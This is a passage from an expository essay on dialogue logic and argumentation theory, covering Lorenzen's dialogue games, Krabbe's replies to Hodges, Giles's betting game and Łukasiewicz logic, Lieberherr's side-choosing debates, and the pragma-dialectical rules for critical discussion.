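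How strong this explanation is depends on whether the symmetry is required. Rahman holds that the rules for logical words must be the same for both players. Krabbe thinks each word has two rules, one for challenging the Proponent's claims and another for questioning the Opponent about her concessions. He says the two rules happen to coincide for the six words in the table, but other logicians have described an operator for which they don't. If he is right, symmetry alone cannot be the reason for rejecting tonk.

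### Why the copying rule binds only the Proponent

The copying rule for basic statements treats the players differently, because it stops only the Proponent from bringing in facts of his own. If he can still win however the Opponent plays, his thesis holds whatever the facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the rule with the passage in the *Gorgias* where Socrates will accept no witness except Polus. On this view, the best support for a claim is that the other person has already granted it.

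The rule must bind only the Proponent. Rahman and Redmond point out that if it bound both players, neither could ever make a basic statement, because each would have to wait for the other. If it bound neither, the Proponent could defend "it is raining and windy" by stating each half when the Opponent asked for it, and she could not challenge him.

Krabbe reports that many people thought the structural rules should stay the same when the players swap places. That would make sense if the players were two people with rival theories, since a rule that let only one of them introduce facts would be unfair. Krabbe replies that Lorenzen's game suits a different kind of dispute, in which one person criticises another's position on its own terms.

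He imagines that Abelard holds a set of theological beliefs and Eloise wants to show that they have unwelcome consequences. She puts forward a statement that Abelard will dislike: if God is omnipotent, He can create a stone that He cannot lift. She needn't believe it, because she claims only that Abelard cannot reject it while he keeps his other beliefs. Eloise is the Proponent, and Abelard is the Opponent, with his beliefs as concessions. Abelard challenges her by granting that God is omnipotent, and she then has to show that he must accept that God can create such a stone.

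Suppose Abelard has also conceded that if God can perform any action, He can create any object. Eloise can then ask him either to grant that God can perform any action, and therefore that He can create any object, or to challenge the claim about actions. In the formal game, this move looks like an attack on Abelard's "if" statement, but Krabbe reads it as a question, since it would be odd for Eloise to attack a concession she wants to use.

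The copying rule is reasonable in this setting because Eloise is trying to show what Abelard's position commits him to, and facts he doesn't accept can't help her do that. But it is reasonable only because she is no longer trying to show that the stone claim is true. If Abelard's theology is mistaken, she can win with a false thesis.

### Hodges's objections and Krabbe's replies

The logician Wilfrid Hodges (2010), in *Four paradigms for logical games*, calls Lorenzen's games "a paradigm example of obfuscation". He mainly objects that nobody in the Opponent's place would have a sensible reason to play as she does. When the Proponent claims "A and B", she picks one half, so he doesn't have to prove the other. When he claims "if A then B", she states A, which he would have assumed anyway, since that is the standard way to prove such a claim. Lorenzen called these moves attacks, but they seem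 to help the Proponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and games compares the Opponent to an oral examiner who asks a candidate to prove just one half of a theorem.

Hodges also finds that having two players doesn't even separate claims that need proof from assumptions. If the thesis is "if (if A then B) then C", the Opponent challenges it by stating "if A then B", and the Proponent can challenge that by stating A, so either player may introduce an assumption. Hodges concludes that some of the rules exist only to make the right theorems provable. On this view, Lorenzen started from a proof system and presented it as a debate.

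Hodges and Krabbe had argued about this in print in 2001. Hodges concluded then that games provide useful metaphors for logical ideas but don't really explain them. In his paper, Krabbe answers Hodges's objections one at a time and concedes a fair amount.

Krabbe agrees that "attack" is the wrong word for a move that helps the other player, and he prefers "challenge". But he denies that such moves mean the players have stopped competing. Abelard helps Eloise only because the rules leave him no move that would help her less, which happens in many competitive games. When he asks for one half of an "and" statement, he may also be saving the other half for a later round.

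Krabbe finds the copying rule "unnecessary, and even a bit awkward". Taken literally, it seems to prevent anyone from opening a discussion with a basic thesis that the other side hasn't conceded. In 1982 he and Else Barth replaced it. In their version, a player who has to defend something the other player has already conceded may say "You said so yourself!" and win that line of argument. Under their other rules, only the Proponent can ever say this. One can then prove that the Proponent loses nothing by following Lorenzen's rule, so the old rule becomes good advice rather than a requirement.

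Hodges objected that people often grant something for the sake of argument and attack it later. Krabbe answered that doing so withdraws the concession and starts a new line of argument. Within a single line, a player who attacks their own concession should lose as soon as the other player points it out.

A further objection is that nobody can bring new material into the discussion once it is under way. Krabbe accepts that this is unrealistic. In 1988 he proposed "creative moves", which let the Proponent put forward any sentence he likes in support of his claim. The Opponent must then challenge the sentence or concede it. If she concedes it, he must then defend his original claim with its help. Creative moves may make the discussion more natural, but Krabbe reports that the Proponent has a winning strategy with them exactly when he has one without them. Krabbe also considers letting the Opponent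 pause to investigate the facts and update her concessions, but says that this would no longer be criticism from the inside.

Hodges also complained that Lorenzen overlooked one way of attacking a claim, which is to argue that it is useless even if true. Krabbe replied that Lorenzen left out the other way as well, arguing that the claim is false. The Opponent makes no arguments and only asks the Proponent to back up what he has said.

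Krabbe's replies give the Opponent the motive that Hodges could not find. Abelard, the Opponent, wants to avoid admitting something that his own beliefs imply, so it makes sense for him to test Eloise's argument where he thinks it is weakest. The replies give less support to Lorenzen's larger hope of founding logic on debate, because Krabbe defends the rules for only one kind of dispute and rewrites some of them. Hodges accepts that games like Krabbe's successfully model rational dialogue.

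Rahman defends the larger hope, arguing that Hodges looks only at winning strategies and misses the individual plays, where the words get their meaning. In an example he borrows from the logician Per Martin-Löf, a child tells her mother that she can swim, the mother says "Show me!", and the child swims. On this view, understanding a statement means knowing what you would have to do if someone said "show me". This works well for "something is F", where the defender has to produce an example, but less well for "if A then B", where the challenger has to supply A before the defender does anything. Hodges found this move, among others, hard to explain.

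### Five degrees of winning

In Lorenzen's game, Abelard gets one attempt. If he asks for one half of Eloise's thesis and she defends it, he loses, even if she could never have defended the other half. Krabbe suggests letting him go back and try the option he passed over, and giving Eloise a similar right. Each play then becomes one "chain of arguments" within a longer discussion. A player who abandons a chain loses it, and whoever wins the last chain wins the discussion. The change doesn't affect who has a winning strategy, but it makes a lucky win much less likely.

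Krabbe then distinguishes five things that Eloise might achieve, from weakest to strongest. He adapts the list from 1977 work by Barth and Jo Martens and adds the fourth item himself.

1. She wins one chain of arguments.
2. She wins every chain that Abelard actually brings up, until he can think of no other.
3. She has a winning strategy against anyone who makes the same concessions as Abelard.
4. She has such a strategy, and the people she and Abelard belong with generally accept those concessions.
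5. She has a winning strategy whatever the other player concedes.

If the Proponent wins *p* and (*p* → *p*) because the Opponent challenged it poorly, he has won one chain, but he would lose the next if she could go back and ask for the other half. He can win (*p* and *q*) → *p* whatever she concedes. Most real arguments lie somewhere between these two cases. Krabbe thinks that winning every chain the other person can think of is a respectable way to win a discussion by rational means, though it is not a proof.

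According to Krabbe, it is a mistake to claim a higher degree than one has reached, but none of the five is a mistake in itself. For example, someone might say a thesis is proved after answering only one particular opponent. Socrates arguably made this mistake when he refuted Polus using Polus's own admissions and then declared that he had spoken the truth. Even a win that does not depend on what the other player concedes holds only for people who accept the same rules, as the dispute over *p* or not *p* shows.

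The middle degrees are only as reliable as the concessions they depend on. Krabbe gives the example of a speaker who claims to be named Julius Caesar. If the other person has granted that a person's name is whatever he calls himself, and that the speaker calls himself Julius Caesar, the claim is defensible, even though the game gives neither player a way to check it against outside evidence such as a birth certificate.

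Several critics, including Hintikka, have objected for this reason that the dialogues are too formal to be real dialogues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lorenzen and Lorenz began with "material" dialogues, in which basic statements have content, although the formal version later got most of the attention. Some of their successors now let a player ask for the evidence behind a basic statement. A passport, for instance, might serve as the reason for saying that the philosopher Bachir Diagne is from Senegal. Robin Giles instead made both players bet on their basic statements.

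## Giles's betting game: both sides pay for false statements

In the 1970s the mathematical physicist Robin Giles designed a dialogue game in which the players check basic statements, and each pays the other for those they made that turn out false. In Lorenzen and Lorenz's formal game, a player can state that it is raining without risk, because nobody checks whether it is. *Dialogue games for fuzzy logics* (Roschger, 2008) explains that Giles wanted an operational foundation for reasoning in physical theories, one based on experiments people can carry out. Giles kept Lorenzen's way of breaking complex statements into basic ones, but replaced the copying rule with bets.

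### The rules and the stakes

Each basic statement has its own experiment, which both players accept as its test. A player who asserts *p* bets that the next run of the experiment for *p* will succeed. The result may vary from one run to the next, but the chance of success stays the same. Once the players have broken down or dropped every complex statement, they run the experiments, and each player pays the other one euro for each of their own basic statements that fails. A player who has asserted *p* twice needs two successful runs to avoid paying.

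Fermüller explains in *Re-visiting Giles's Game* (2022) that Giles took over Lorenzen's rules for "if", "or" and "and". Giles added a payment to the rule for "not", so a player who asserts "not A" must pay one euro if the other player asserts A.

The players may attack each complex statement only once, but in any order, and either player may be the first to assert a basic statement. They may also choose not to attack a statement, which matters for "if" and "not" because attacking "if A then B" or "not A" means asserting A and paying if A fails.

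A player who asserts "A and B" has to state only the half that the other player picks. Giles defended this rule by a principle of limited liability, under which a single assertion never risks more than one euro. If the asserter had to state both halves, the asserter could lose two euros on one assertion. Fermüller and Metcalfe, in *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic*, add a stronger "and" that respects the same limit. A player who asserts it either states both halves or pays one euro.

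Write r(*p*) for the chance that *p* fails. If the Opponent ends up having asserted *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and the Proponent *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then the Proponent's expected loss in euros is

r(*q*₁) + … + r(*q*ₙ) − r(*p*₁) − … − r(*p*ₘ).

The Proponent wins if this number is zero or less. The actual payments don't affect who wins, so the Proponent can win a play and still end up a euro poorer.

### A worked example

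Let *p* succeed with a chance of 0.8 and *q* with a chance of 0.6. The Proponent asserts "if *p* then *q*", the Opponent attacks by asserting *p*, and he has to assert *q*. He expects to pay 0.4 and to receive 0.2, so his expected loss is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the two experiments are independent, the possible results are as follows:

| *p* | *q* | Chance | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.48 | Nobody pays. |
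| succeeds | fails | 0.32 | The Proponent pays one euro. |
| fails | succeeds | 0.12 | The Opponent pays one euro. |
| fails | fails | 0.08 | Each owes one euro, and the debts cancel. |

The Proponent loses no money in 68% of plays, although his statement is a bad bet. The payments in a single play are therefore a poor way to judge the statement.

The expected loss is 1 minus the statement's truth value in Łukasiewicz logic, which Jan Łukasiewicz introduced in the 1930s. It belongs to a family of logics that he first proposed for statements about an unsettled future. A statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). "If A then B" has the value 1 when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its value is 1 minus the difference between their values. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.6, "if *p* then *q*" has the value 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.2.

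Now suppose the Proponent asserts "if *q* then *p*" instead. The Opponent doesn't attack, because she would expect to pay 0.4 and receive only 0.2. The Proponent's expected loss is therefore zero, which matches the truth value of 1. If she had to attack, he would expect to gain 0.2, and the statement would have a truth value above 1. *Games and Analytic Proof Systems* (Fermüller, 2017) shows that such values make sense in Abelian logic, where any number can be a truth value. To get Łukasiewicz logic, the game must limit basic statements to values from 0 to 1, let players refuse to attack, and cap the loss on a single assertion.

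In the same example, the two kinds of "and" lead to different expected losses. With the ordinary "and", the Opponent picks *q*, the riskier half, and the Proponent expects to lose 0.4 euros. With the stronger "and", the Proponent states both halves and expects to lose 0.6 euros, which is less than the one euro he could pay instead.

### If only the Proponent paid

In Giles's game, both players pay for false statements at the same rate. To see why this matters, consider a variant, not proposed by Giles, in which only the Proponent pays.

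The Proponent asserts "if *p* then *p*", which is true by its form alone. The Opponent attacks by asserting *p*, and the Proponent must then assert *p* too. Each assertion of *p* has a 0.2 chance of failing. If only the Proponent pays for false statements, he loses 0.2 on average for asserting a logical truth. If both players pay, his expected loss is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The two runs testing *p* can still come out differently, but they are as likely to differ in his favour as in the Opponent's.

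The one-sided rule also distorts the cost of other statements. "If *p* then *q*" would cost the Proponent 0.4 euros, the same as asserting *q* alone. The distortion is worst for denials, because whenever he said "not *p*", the Opponent could assert *p* for free and collect a euro, even if the experiment for *p* had never succeeded. With equal penalties, she would lose a euro herself by asserting a *p* that always fails.

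Someone who says "if *p* then *q*" doesn't vouch for *p*. In Giles's game, the Opponent vouches for *p* when she attacks the statement, and she pays if *p* is false. This keeps the Proponent from paying for a condition he never claimed would hold. A version in which only the Proponent pays for false statements is also zero-sum, because his payments go to the Opponent. The zero-sum rewards that researchers propose for AI debaters therefore don't by themselves guarantee equal penalties for false claims.

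Fermüller has generalised the point to games whose payoffs meet three conditions. The payoff must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the two players' final statements turns a gain into an equal loss. Groups of statements with equal payoffs must be interchangeable whatever else the players have asserted, and replacing a group with a better one must never lower the total. If the rules for attack and defence are also the same for both players, the best result that the Proponent can guarantee always behaves like a truth value. These conditions are sufficient, but a less symmetric game might also work.

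### Giles's theorem

Giles proved that the match in the example holds in general. A statement is valid in Łukasiewicz logic, meaning that it has the value 1 whatever values its basic statements have, exactly when the Proponent can assert it without expecting a loss, whatever the chances of success. Fermüller also gives a finer version for fixed chances, in which a statement has the truth value 1 − *x* exactly when the Proponent can keep his expected loss to at most *x* and the Opponent can keep it from falling below *x*.

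The proof works backwards from the end of a play. Suppose the Proponent has asserted "if A then B". A sensible Opponent attacks only when B is riskier for him than A is for her. If she attacks, the statement adds the difference between the two risks to his expected loss; otherwise it adds nothing. In both cases, the amount added equals 1 minus the statement's Łukasiewicz value. When the Opponent has asserted the "if" statement, the Proponent chooses whether to attack in the same way, to reduce his expected loss. Fermüller and Metcalfe show that the order in which the players take up the statements doesn't affect the result, so the game needs no turn rule like the one that separates intuitionistic from classical logic in Lorenzen's game.

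A longer play shows how the risks cancel. The thesis is "if not-*p* implies not-*q*, then *q* implies *p*", and the Opponent attacks whenever she can. She attacks the thesis by asserting "if not *p* then not *q*", so the Proponent has to assert "if *q* then *p*". She attacks this with *q*, and he asserts *p*. He then attacks her "if" by asserting "not *p*", and she has to assert "not *q*". Finally, she attacks "not *p*" by asserting *p*, which costs him a euro, and he attacks "not *q*" by asserting *q*, which costs her a euro. Both players have now asserted *p* and *q* once and owe one euro, so his expected net loss is zero whatever the chances of success. If she stops attacking earlier, he does at least as well.

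A law of classical logic can be unsafe to assert in this game, however. Take "*p* or not *p*", where the experiment for *p* succeeds with probability 0.8. The Proponent can assert *p* and expect to lose 0.2, or assert "not *p*" and expect to lose 0.8. He picks *p*, so he still expects to lose 0.2. Fermüller explains that any single run of an experiment either succeeds or fails, but the game tests whether one run succeeds or another run fails. If each experiment always succeeds or always fails, the expected loss disappears and the game agrees with classical logic.

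Unlike Lorenzen's formal game, Giles's result depends on the facts. "If *q* then *p*" is safe in the worked example because *p* is more reliable than *q*, and it would be unsafe if *q* were more reliable. Fermüller therefore compares the game to Hintikka's, which also evaluates a statement against given facts. As in those games, the guarantee assumes best play. A careless Opponent might not challenge "if *p* then *q*", which would let the Proponent avoid a loss he deserved.

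### Players who have to argue against their own view

In Giles's game, the Opponent pays only for statements that she chooses to make. But in many debates somebody else assigns the roles, and an Opponent may have to attack a claim that she believes. The computer scientist Karl Lieberherr has designed scored debates that take this into account, for use in teaching and algorithm competitions. They use games like Hintikka's, in which the player on the correct side of a precise claim always has a winning strategy.

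In *Formal Two-Party Debates*, the players first state whether they think the claim is true. If they disagree, the believer becomes the Proponent, the doubter becomes the Opponent, and the winner scores a point. If both believe the claim, one of them is chosen at random to play the Opponent as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate scores a point for winning, because the Proponent has failed to defend a side he chose, but loses nothing for losing. Likewise, a player who has to defend a claim that both reject loses nothing for losing.

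One sample claim is that there are only 13 ways to put brackets in a product of five numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe this and Alice has to oppose it. There are in fact 14 ways, so by searching carefully she can find one that Bob has left out and score a point for refuting a claim she had believed. If the number in the claim had been 14, no search could have helped her, and losing would not have shown that she had made a mistake.

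*Side-Choosing Games for Human Computation and Education*, which presents Lieberherr's work with his student Ahmed Abdelmeged, explains why the losers are treated differently. A player who chose a side and lost either picked the wrong side or played it badly, but a player who was assigned a side may have lost without doing either.

Abdelmeged (2014), in *Organizing Computational Problem Solving Communities via Collusion-Resistant Semantic Game Tournaments*, considers a tournament that ignores the distinction. Two perfect players debate a true claim twice, swapping roles in between. Both believe the claim, so each wins as Proponent and loses as a forced Opponent, although neither has made a mistake. When roles come from a single random draw, as in *Formal Two-Party Debates*, penalising such losses would punish whoever happened to draw the false side. It would probably also make people reluctant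 to play devil's advocate, and claims that everyone believes might then go untested.

The damage grows when players collude. Abdelmeged adds a third player who also knows how to win as Proponent but deliberately loses to the second player. Everyone plays everyone else in both roles, with these results:

| Player | Wins | All losses | Losses on a chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 |
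| Second | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If every loss counts, the first player ranks below the second because of a game the first did not play. If only losses on a chosen side count, the first two players tie for top place and the third comes last.

Xu and Lieberherr (2016) prove in *Design and Secure Evaluation of Side-Choosing Games* that this remedy is essentially the only one for rankings based on each player's wins and losses on chosen and assigned sides. They require that a player's rank never fall because of a win, a game between other people, or a game in which the player's side was assigned. Such a ranking has to ignore wins and count only losses on a chosen side. The devil's advocate then gets no point for winning, though a win still helps her relative to the Proponent, whose record gets worse.

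A clean record is weaker evidence about the claim itself. Xu and Lieberherr point out that a player may choose the wrong side and defend it successfully against weak opponents. They leave open what we can infer from a table of results about whether a claim is true.

Lieberherr's exemption is compatible with Giles's equal penalties, because one could excuse a devil's advocate for losing the debate and still charge her for every false statement of fact she makes in it.

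### Agreed experiments and equal stakes

Giles's players need to agree on the experiments before they can bet. In their quarrel about Paul's car, Paul and Olga could easily test its top speed. But they can't test "the car is safe" until they agree on what counts as safe, which was a large part of their disagreement. Unique events are also hard to handle, because the game's probabilities apply to kinds of experiments that can be repeated. Once the players agree on an experiment, charm and threats won't change its result, but a powerful player might still use them to get a convenient experiment adopted or to discourage an attack.

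Fermüller notes that the failure probabilities are subjective, so each player works out the expected loss from his or her own estimates, and the two may disagree. Suppose both give *p* a 0.8 chance of success, but the Proponent gives *q* 0.9 and the Opponent gives it 0.6. If she attacks "if *p* then *q*", he expects to gain 0.1 and she expects to gain 0.2. They therefore disagree about whether he has won, and it would take many runs of the experiment for *q* to show whose estimate is better. A valid statement doesn't have this problem because the Proponent can avoid an expected loss whatever the probabilities are.

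Equal penalties may not affect both players equally. If the Opponent has no money, the Proponent pays for his false statements but collects nothing for hers, so his expected loss on "if *p* then *p*" is 0.2, as in the one-sided game. Even when both players can pay, there is a 16% chance that only the Proponent has to pay and the same chance that only the Opponent does. This is a fair bet for someone who cares only about the average, but a bad one for a Proponent who minds losing a euro twice as much as he enjoys winning one.

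An Opponent who doesn't care about a euro has little reason to look for the Proponent's weakest statement, so if he avoids a loss, that is poor evidence that his thesis was safe. Lieberherr's points can't bankrupt anyone, but they matter only to players who want them. Xu and Lieberherr accept that a competition has to offer money or fame to attract strong players.

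## The rules of critical discussion: why authority, seduction and force are barred

Giles's players settle their dispute by experiment, and no threat or flattery can change the result. Most disputes have no such test, so the players must judge for themselves whether an argument is good enough, and a frightened or overawed player may judge badly. From the 1970s onwards, the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that includes a code of conduct for disputes of this kind. Long before then, philosophers were trying to distinguish proper from improper ways of getting people to agree.

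### Locke's four kinds of argument

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), described four kinds of argument that people use to win others over, or at least to silence them:

- In an argument from respect (*ad verecundiam*), the speaker cites people whose learning, eminence or power has made their name, and treats it as immodest to contradict them.
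- In an argument from ignorance (*ad ignorantiam*), the speaker demands that the other person either accept a proof or produce a better one.
- In an argument from the other man's own principles (*ad hominem*), the speaker draws consequences from what that man already believes or has conceded.
- In an argument to judgment (*ad judicium*), the speaker offers proofs based on the foundations of knowledge or probability.

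Locke thought that only arguments to judgment bring real instruction. A person may keep quiet out of modesty, fail to offer a better proof out of ignorance, or find out that his own view is mistaken, but none of this shows that the other person is right.

*Ad hominem* now usually means a personal attack, but Locke used the term for arguing from an opponent's own principles or concessions. Eloise criticises Abelard's theology this way. Socrates used the same method against Polus, and refused to count reputable witnesses or threats as refutation.

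Locke's description of respect for authority groups the learned with the powerful, although a learned person's opinion often has some connection with the truth and a powerful person's need not. His complaint is about shame, which can stop someone from questioning either.

### The Erlangen conditions and Habermas's formula

Lorenzen and his colleagues in the Erlangen school, among them Oswald Schwemmer and Friedrich Kambartel, wanted to know how people with conflicting interests could use rules to reach agreement. Jelonnek (2024), in *Dialogischer Sprachaufbau*, illustrates the problem with two brothers quarrelling in a café. One works for a company that makes infantry rifles, and the other is a pacifist. The pacifist says that nobody may ever permit weapons, and his brother replies that people may always permit them for protection.

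Jelonnek gives three conditions for a rational dialogue between such people. They must be free from prejudice towards themselves and others (*Unvoreingenommenheit*), and their arguments must be free from compulsion (*Zwanglosigkeit*). The third condition is credibility (*Glaubwürdigkeit*), which Jelonnek also calls *nicht-Persuasivität*. In English the conditions usually appear as "unprejudiced, unforced and non-persuasive".

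"Non-persuasive" is a confusing translation, since the brothers hope to convince each other. German separates *überzeugen*, to convince someone with reasons, from *überreden*, to talk someone into something, and the condition rules out only the second. Jelonnek takes it to exclude anyone who asserts something without being convinced of it. That would exclude Lieberherr's devil's advocates, and also Eloise, who need not believe the claim she defends.

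Freedom from prejudice raises a different problem, because nobody can see whether another person is prejudiced. Jelonnek says that the dialogue excludes people who cling rigidly to their views. A player could therefore accuse a stubborn critic of prejudice to get the critic excluded and avoid answering the criticism.

Schwemmer (1978), in *Praxis, Methode und Vernunft*, offers a test that is easier to apply because it concerns the means a speaker uses. Someone who argues tries to get others to follow a proposal using only meaningful speech. Banging a fist on the table and physical coercion fail this test. Threatening sanctions also fails because a threat, though made of words, works by announcing an action. Schwemmer admits that the line is harder to draw when people agree out of fear or joy at what they expect to happen.

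The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this ideal its best-known formula, "the unforced force of the better argument". For example, someone who follows a proof step by step may feel unable to reject the conclusion, although nobody is making them accept it. Habermas (1998) calls the answers people give under such conditions "rationally motivated". The formula describes a good outcome, but it doesn't give a way to recognise one, because people who give in to pressure may sincerely believe that the argument convinced them.

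### Four stages and ten rules

ICAR's *Logics for Dialogues* describes the Erlangen school's rational dialogue as a precursor of pragma-dialectics. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst made an important change to it by judging what the players say rather than what they may think or feel, because people are accountable only for what they say (van Eemeren, 2018, *Argumentation Theory*).

Their ideal dispute, a "critical discussion", has four stages. In the confrontation stage, one player makes a claim and the other expresses doubt. In the opening stage, the players become Proponent and Opponent and agree on rules and starting points. In the argumentation stage, the Proponent defends the claim against the Opponent's criticism. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence succeeded, and either the Proponent withdraws the claim or the Opponent withdraws the doubt.

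Real disputes seldom go through the stages in order. Paul and Olga, for instance, skipped the opening stage when they argued about his car. They never agreed on what "safe" means or whether newspapers are a good source on airbags, and they ran into both problems later.

The code itself consists of ten rules. The breaches in this table are invented continuations of the car dispute.

| Rule | What it requires | A breach |
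|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither player may stop the other from making or doubting a claim. | Olga, who is Paul's employer, hints that he could lose his job. |
| 2. Obligation to defend | A player who makes a claim must defend it on request. | Paul tells Olga to prove that the car is dangerous. |
| 3. Standpoint | A player may attack only a claim that the other has made. | Olga attacks the claim that the car can never crash. |
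| 4. Relevance | A player must defend a claim with arguments that bear on it. | Paul describes how much his children love the car. |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | A player may not invent unstated premises for the other or disown his own. | Paul cites the airbag but denies assuming that airbags protect people. |
| 6. Starting point | A player may not pretend that something is agreed, or deny something that is. | Olga grants that there is an airbag and later demands proof of it. |
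| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a player spells out in full must be logically valid. | Paul says that all safe cars have airbags and his has one, so it is safe. |
| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning must follow a suitable pattern and apply it correctly. | Paul says that the car is safe because most people think so. |
| 9. Conclusion | A failed defence ends the claim, and a successful one ends the doubt. | Olga admits that Paul has met every objection but won't drop her doubt. |
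| 10. Language | Players must speak clearly and may not deliberately misread each other. | Paul switches between "safe in a crash" and "safe from thieves". |

To succeed under a more technical version of the code, the Proponent has to establish both that his reasons are acceptable and that they support the claim, while the Opponent needs to defeat only one of these. Olga, for example, accepted that the car had an airbag and disputed only whether that made it safe.

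### Threats, pity, reputation and the burden of proof

A threat, which can be polite, breaks Rule 1 because it discourages the other player from making or doubting a claim. *Fallacies (1)*, a chapter from a textbook on the theory, gives the example of a client who tells a company that it must of course make its own decision, but should remember who its top clients are.

An appeal to pity can break the same rule. In the chapter's example, a student asks how the teacher could have failed a thesis the student had worked on night and day. This pressures the teacher to withdraw the criticism. A speaker who stirs up an audience's feelings as a substitute for arguing breaks Rule 4 instead.

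Appealing to a reputation can break three different rules. Someone who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" is offering a personal guarantee to avoid defending the claim, which breaks Rule 2. Someone who parades their own qualities in place of an argument breaks Rule 4. Citing an eminent theologian on the causes of war breaks Rule 8, because the theologian is an expert in a different field. Older textbooks treated all three as a single fallacy, the *argumentum ad verecundiam*.

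Shifting the burden of proof breaks Rule 2. It resembles Locke's argument from ignorance and usually takes the form "You first prove that it isn't so." One of the textbook's examples is a letter that the Dutch television tax office sent to households missing from its database. People without a television had to fill in a form saying so, although it was the office that suspected them of owning one.

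If both players have made claims, each must defend their own, and they need only decide who goes first. The textbook suggests starting with the claim that is easiest to defend. Suppose a divorced woman seeks more alimony because she thinks her former husband's income has risen. She can't see his bank records, so a judge may ask him to produce them. This is also a sensible way to find out the truth, because if he could easily show that his income hasn't risen but refuses to, his refusal is some evidence that it has.

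Van Eemeren and his colleagues asked people without training in argument analysis to rate such moves in short dialogues, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). These are some of the average ratings, next to those for comparable moves that broke no rule:

| Move | Rating | Comparable acceptable move |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Indirect threat | 3.72 | 5.41 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
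| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Promising that the claim is right | 3.29 | 5.18 |

The results suggest that most people would find the rules fair, although the researchers used clear-cut examples, and the people who explained their ratings rarely mentioned a general rule. But people rated indirect threats close to 4, meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable, even though such threats can frighten someone just as effectively as direct ones.

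### Agreed starting points

The shared reference in a critical discussion is the list of starting points that the players agree on in the opening stage. It can include facts, values and ways of checking new information, such as an encyclopaedia or an experiment. When the Opponent questions a premise, the players see whether it is on the list. If it is, she has to accept it for the rest of the discussion. If it isn't, they can check it by an agreed method or hold a smaller discussion about it.

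Van Eemeren sets out how players might negotiate a starting point. Suppose Paul proposes that they accept the manufacturer's crash tests. Olga can agree, refuse, or agree on condition that he also accepts the accident records for that model. If he accepts the condition, the crash tests become a starting point. If he rejects it, she can drop the matter, so that neither source becomes a starting point, or ask what is wrong with the accident records.

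This gives Paul an answer to an Opponent like Bea, who met every reply with another "why?". Under the technical rules, a Proponent doesn't have to defend a claim against someone who won't agree to any shared premises. Nobody wins in that case, but the Opponent cannot present the Proponent's silence as a defeat.

The players don't have to believe their starting points. They may accept one temporarily to find out whether it has absurd consequences, and they can question it in a later discussion. But they may not present a claim as an agreed starting point when it isn't one. For example, a player who says "I can't understand why Fred doesn't do something about that gambling addiction" treats the addiction as established, although nobody has agreed that Fred has one.

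An agreed starting point may still be false. Van Eemeren wants players to check that their list of starting points is consistent and that their methods are adequate, but two people who both think that red cars never crash could still pass the consistency check. *Pragma-Dialectics and the Function of Argumentation* (2006) objects that the theory aims at consensus without placing further conditions on it. This is a little too harsh, because van Eemeren requires the players to reach agreement by following the rules, and he distinguishes resolving a difference this way from settling it by a vote, a draw or a third party's verdict. But the objection is right that the theory defines success as agreement rather than truth.

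Van Eemeren accepts this limit and writes it into the code. A Proponent breaks Rule 9 if he concludes that his thesis is true merely because he has defended it successfully. He would be treating the starting points as established facts, when he and the Opponent have only agreed on them. Likewise, an Opponent may not conclude that a thesis is false merely because its defence failed.

### How pressure makes a win less informative

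Van Eemeren bars illegitimate persuasion because it keeps the players from resolving their disagreement on its merits. People who mainly want to know whether the thesis is true have another reason to bar it, which a simple calculation can show.

Suppose that in every dispute one side is sound and the other is not. When argument decides, the sound side wins 90% of the time. When pressure decides, it wins half the time, because a threat works equally well for true and false claims. If pressure decides half of the disputes, the sound side wins

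0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7,

or 70% of them. The numbers are only an illustration, but tossing a coin in half of the disputes would do exactly the same damage.

How much an onlooker can learn from the result depends on whether argument or pressure decides the dispute. Suppose she gives a thesis a 20% chance of being true and then sees its Proponent win. If argument decides every dispute, she should raise her estimate to 69%. If pressure decides half of them and she can't tell which, she should raise it to only 37% and still think the thesis is probably false.

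Some kinds of pressure work better for liars, because someone willing to invent a heartbreaking story has more stories to choose from than an honest person. The next table varies how often the sound side wins under pressure and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Sound side's wins under pressure | Sound side's wins overall |
|---|---|
| 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 10% | 50% |

In the last row, a win is no longer evidence of who is right. In the first row, pressure favours the truth but still lowers the overall figure from 90% to 80%, because it replaces a better way of deciding.

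Hidden pressure, such as a politely worded threat, is worse than open pressure because the onlooker can't tell which disputes it decided. If she knew, she could ignore those results and learn as much as before from the rest.

Repeating the dispute helps only if the pressure on the players varies. If three pairs argue about the same thesis independently and each has a 70% chance of reaching the right result, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if the same employer pressures all three Proponents, they may all concede, and the onlooker will see a unanimous result that is very weak evidence about the thesis.

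The calculation assumes that the true side is more likely to win an argument. If the better speaker always won, regardless of side, banning threats would make disputes more pleasant but no more informative. The calculation also assumes that argument is a better guide to the truth than whatever the ban removes, which is plausible for threats but often false for expert testimony.

### When the word of an expert is good evidence

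Suppose Paul and Olga disagree about whether Paul's brakes are sound, and neither knows much about brakes. If they argue it out, the better-supported side might win 60% of the time. If a brake engineer gives the right answer 85% of the time, they would do better to ask her than to keep arguing. Banning every appeal to authority would make their result less reliable.

The code allows appeals to experts. Van Eemeren counts them as an ordinary pattern of argument, which Rule 8 permits if the speaker applies it correctly. According to the textbook, laypeople often have no choice but to take an expert's word, but the expert then settles the dispute and the players haven't resolved it themselves.

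The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton proposed six critical questions for checking an appeal to an expert. Applied to the engineer, they are as follows:

1. How credible is she as an expert?
2. Is she an expert on brakes, or only on engines?
3. What exactly did she say, and does it imply that the brakes are sound?
4. Is she honest, or does she have a reason to mislead, such as a commission from the dealer?
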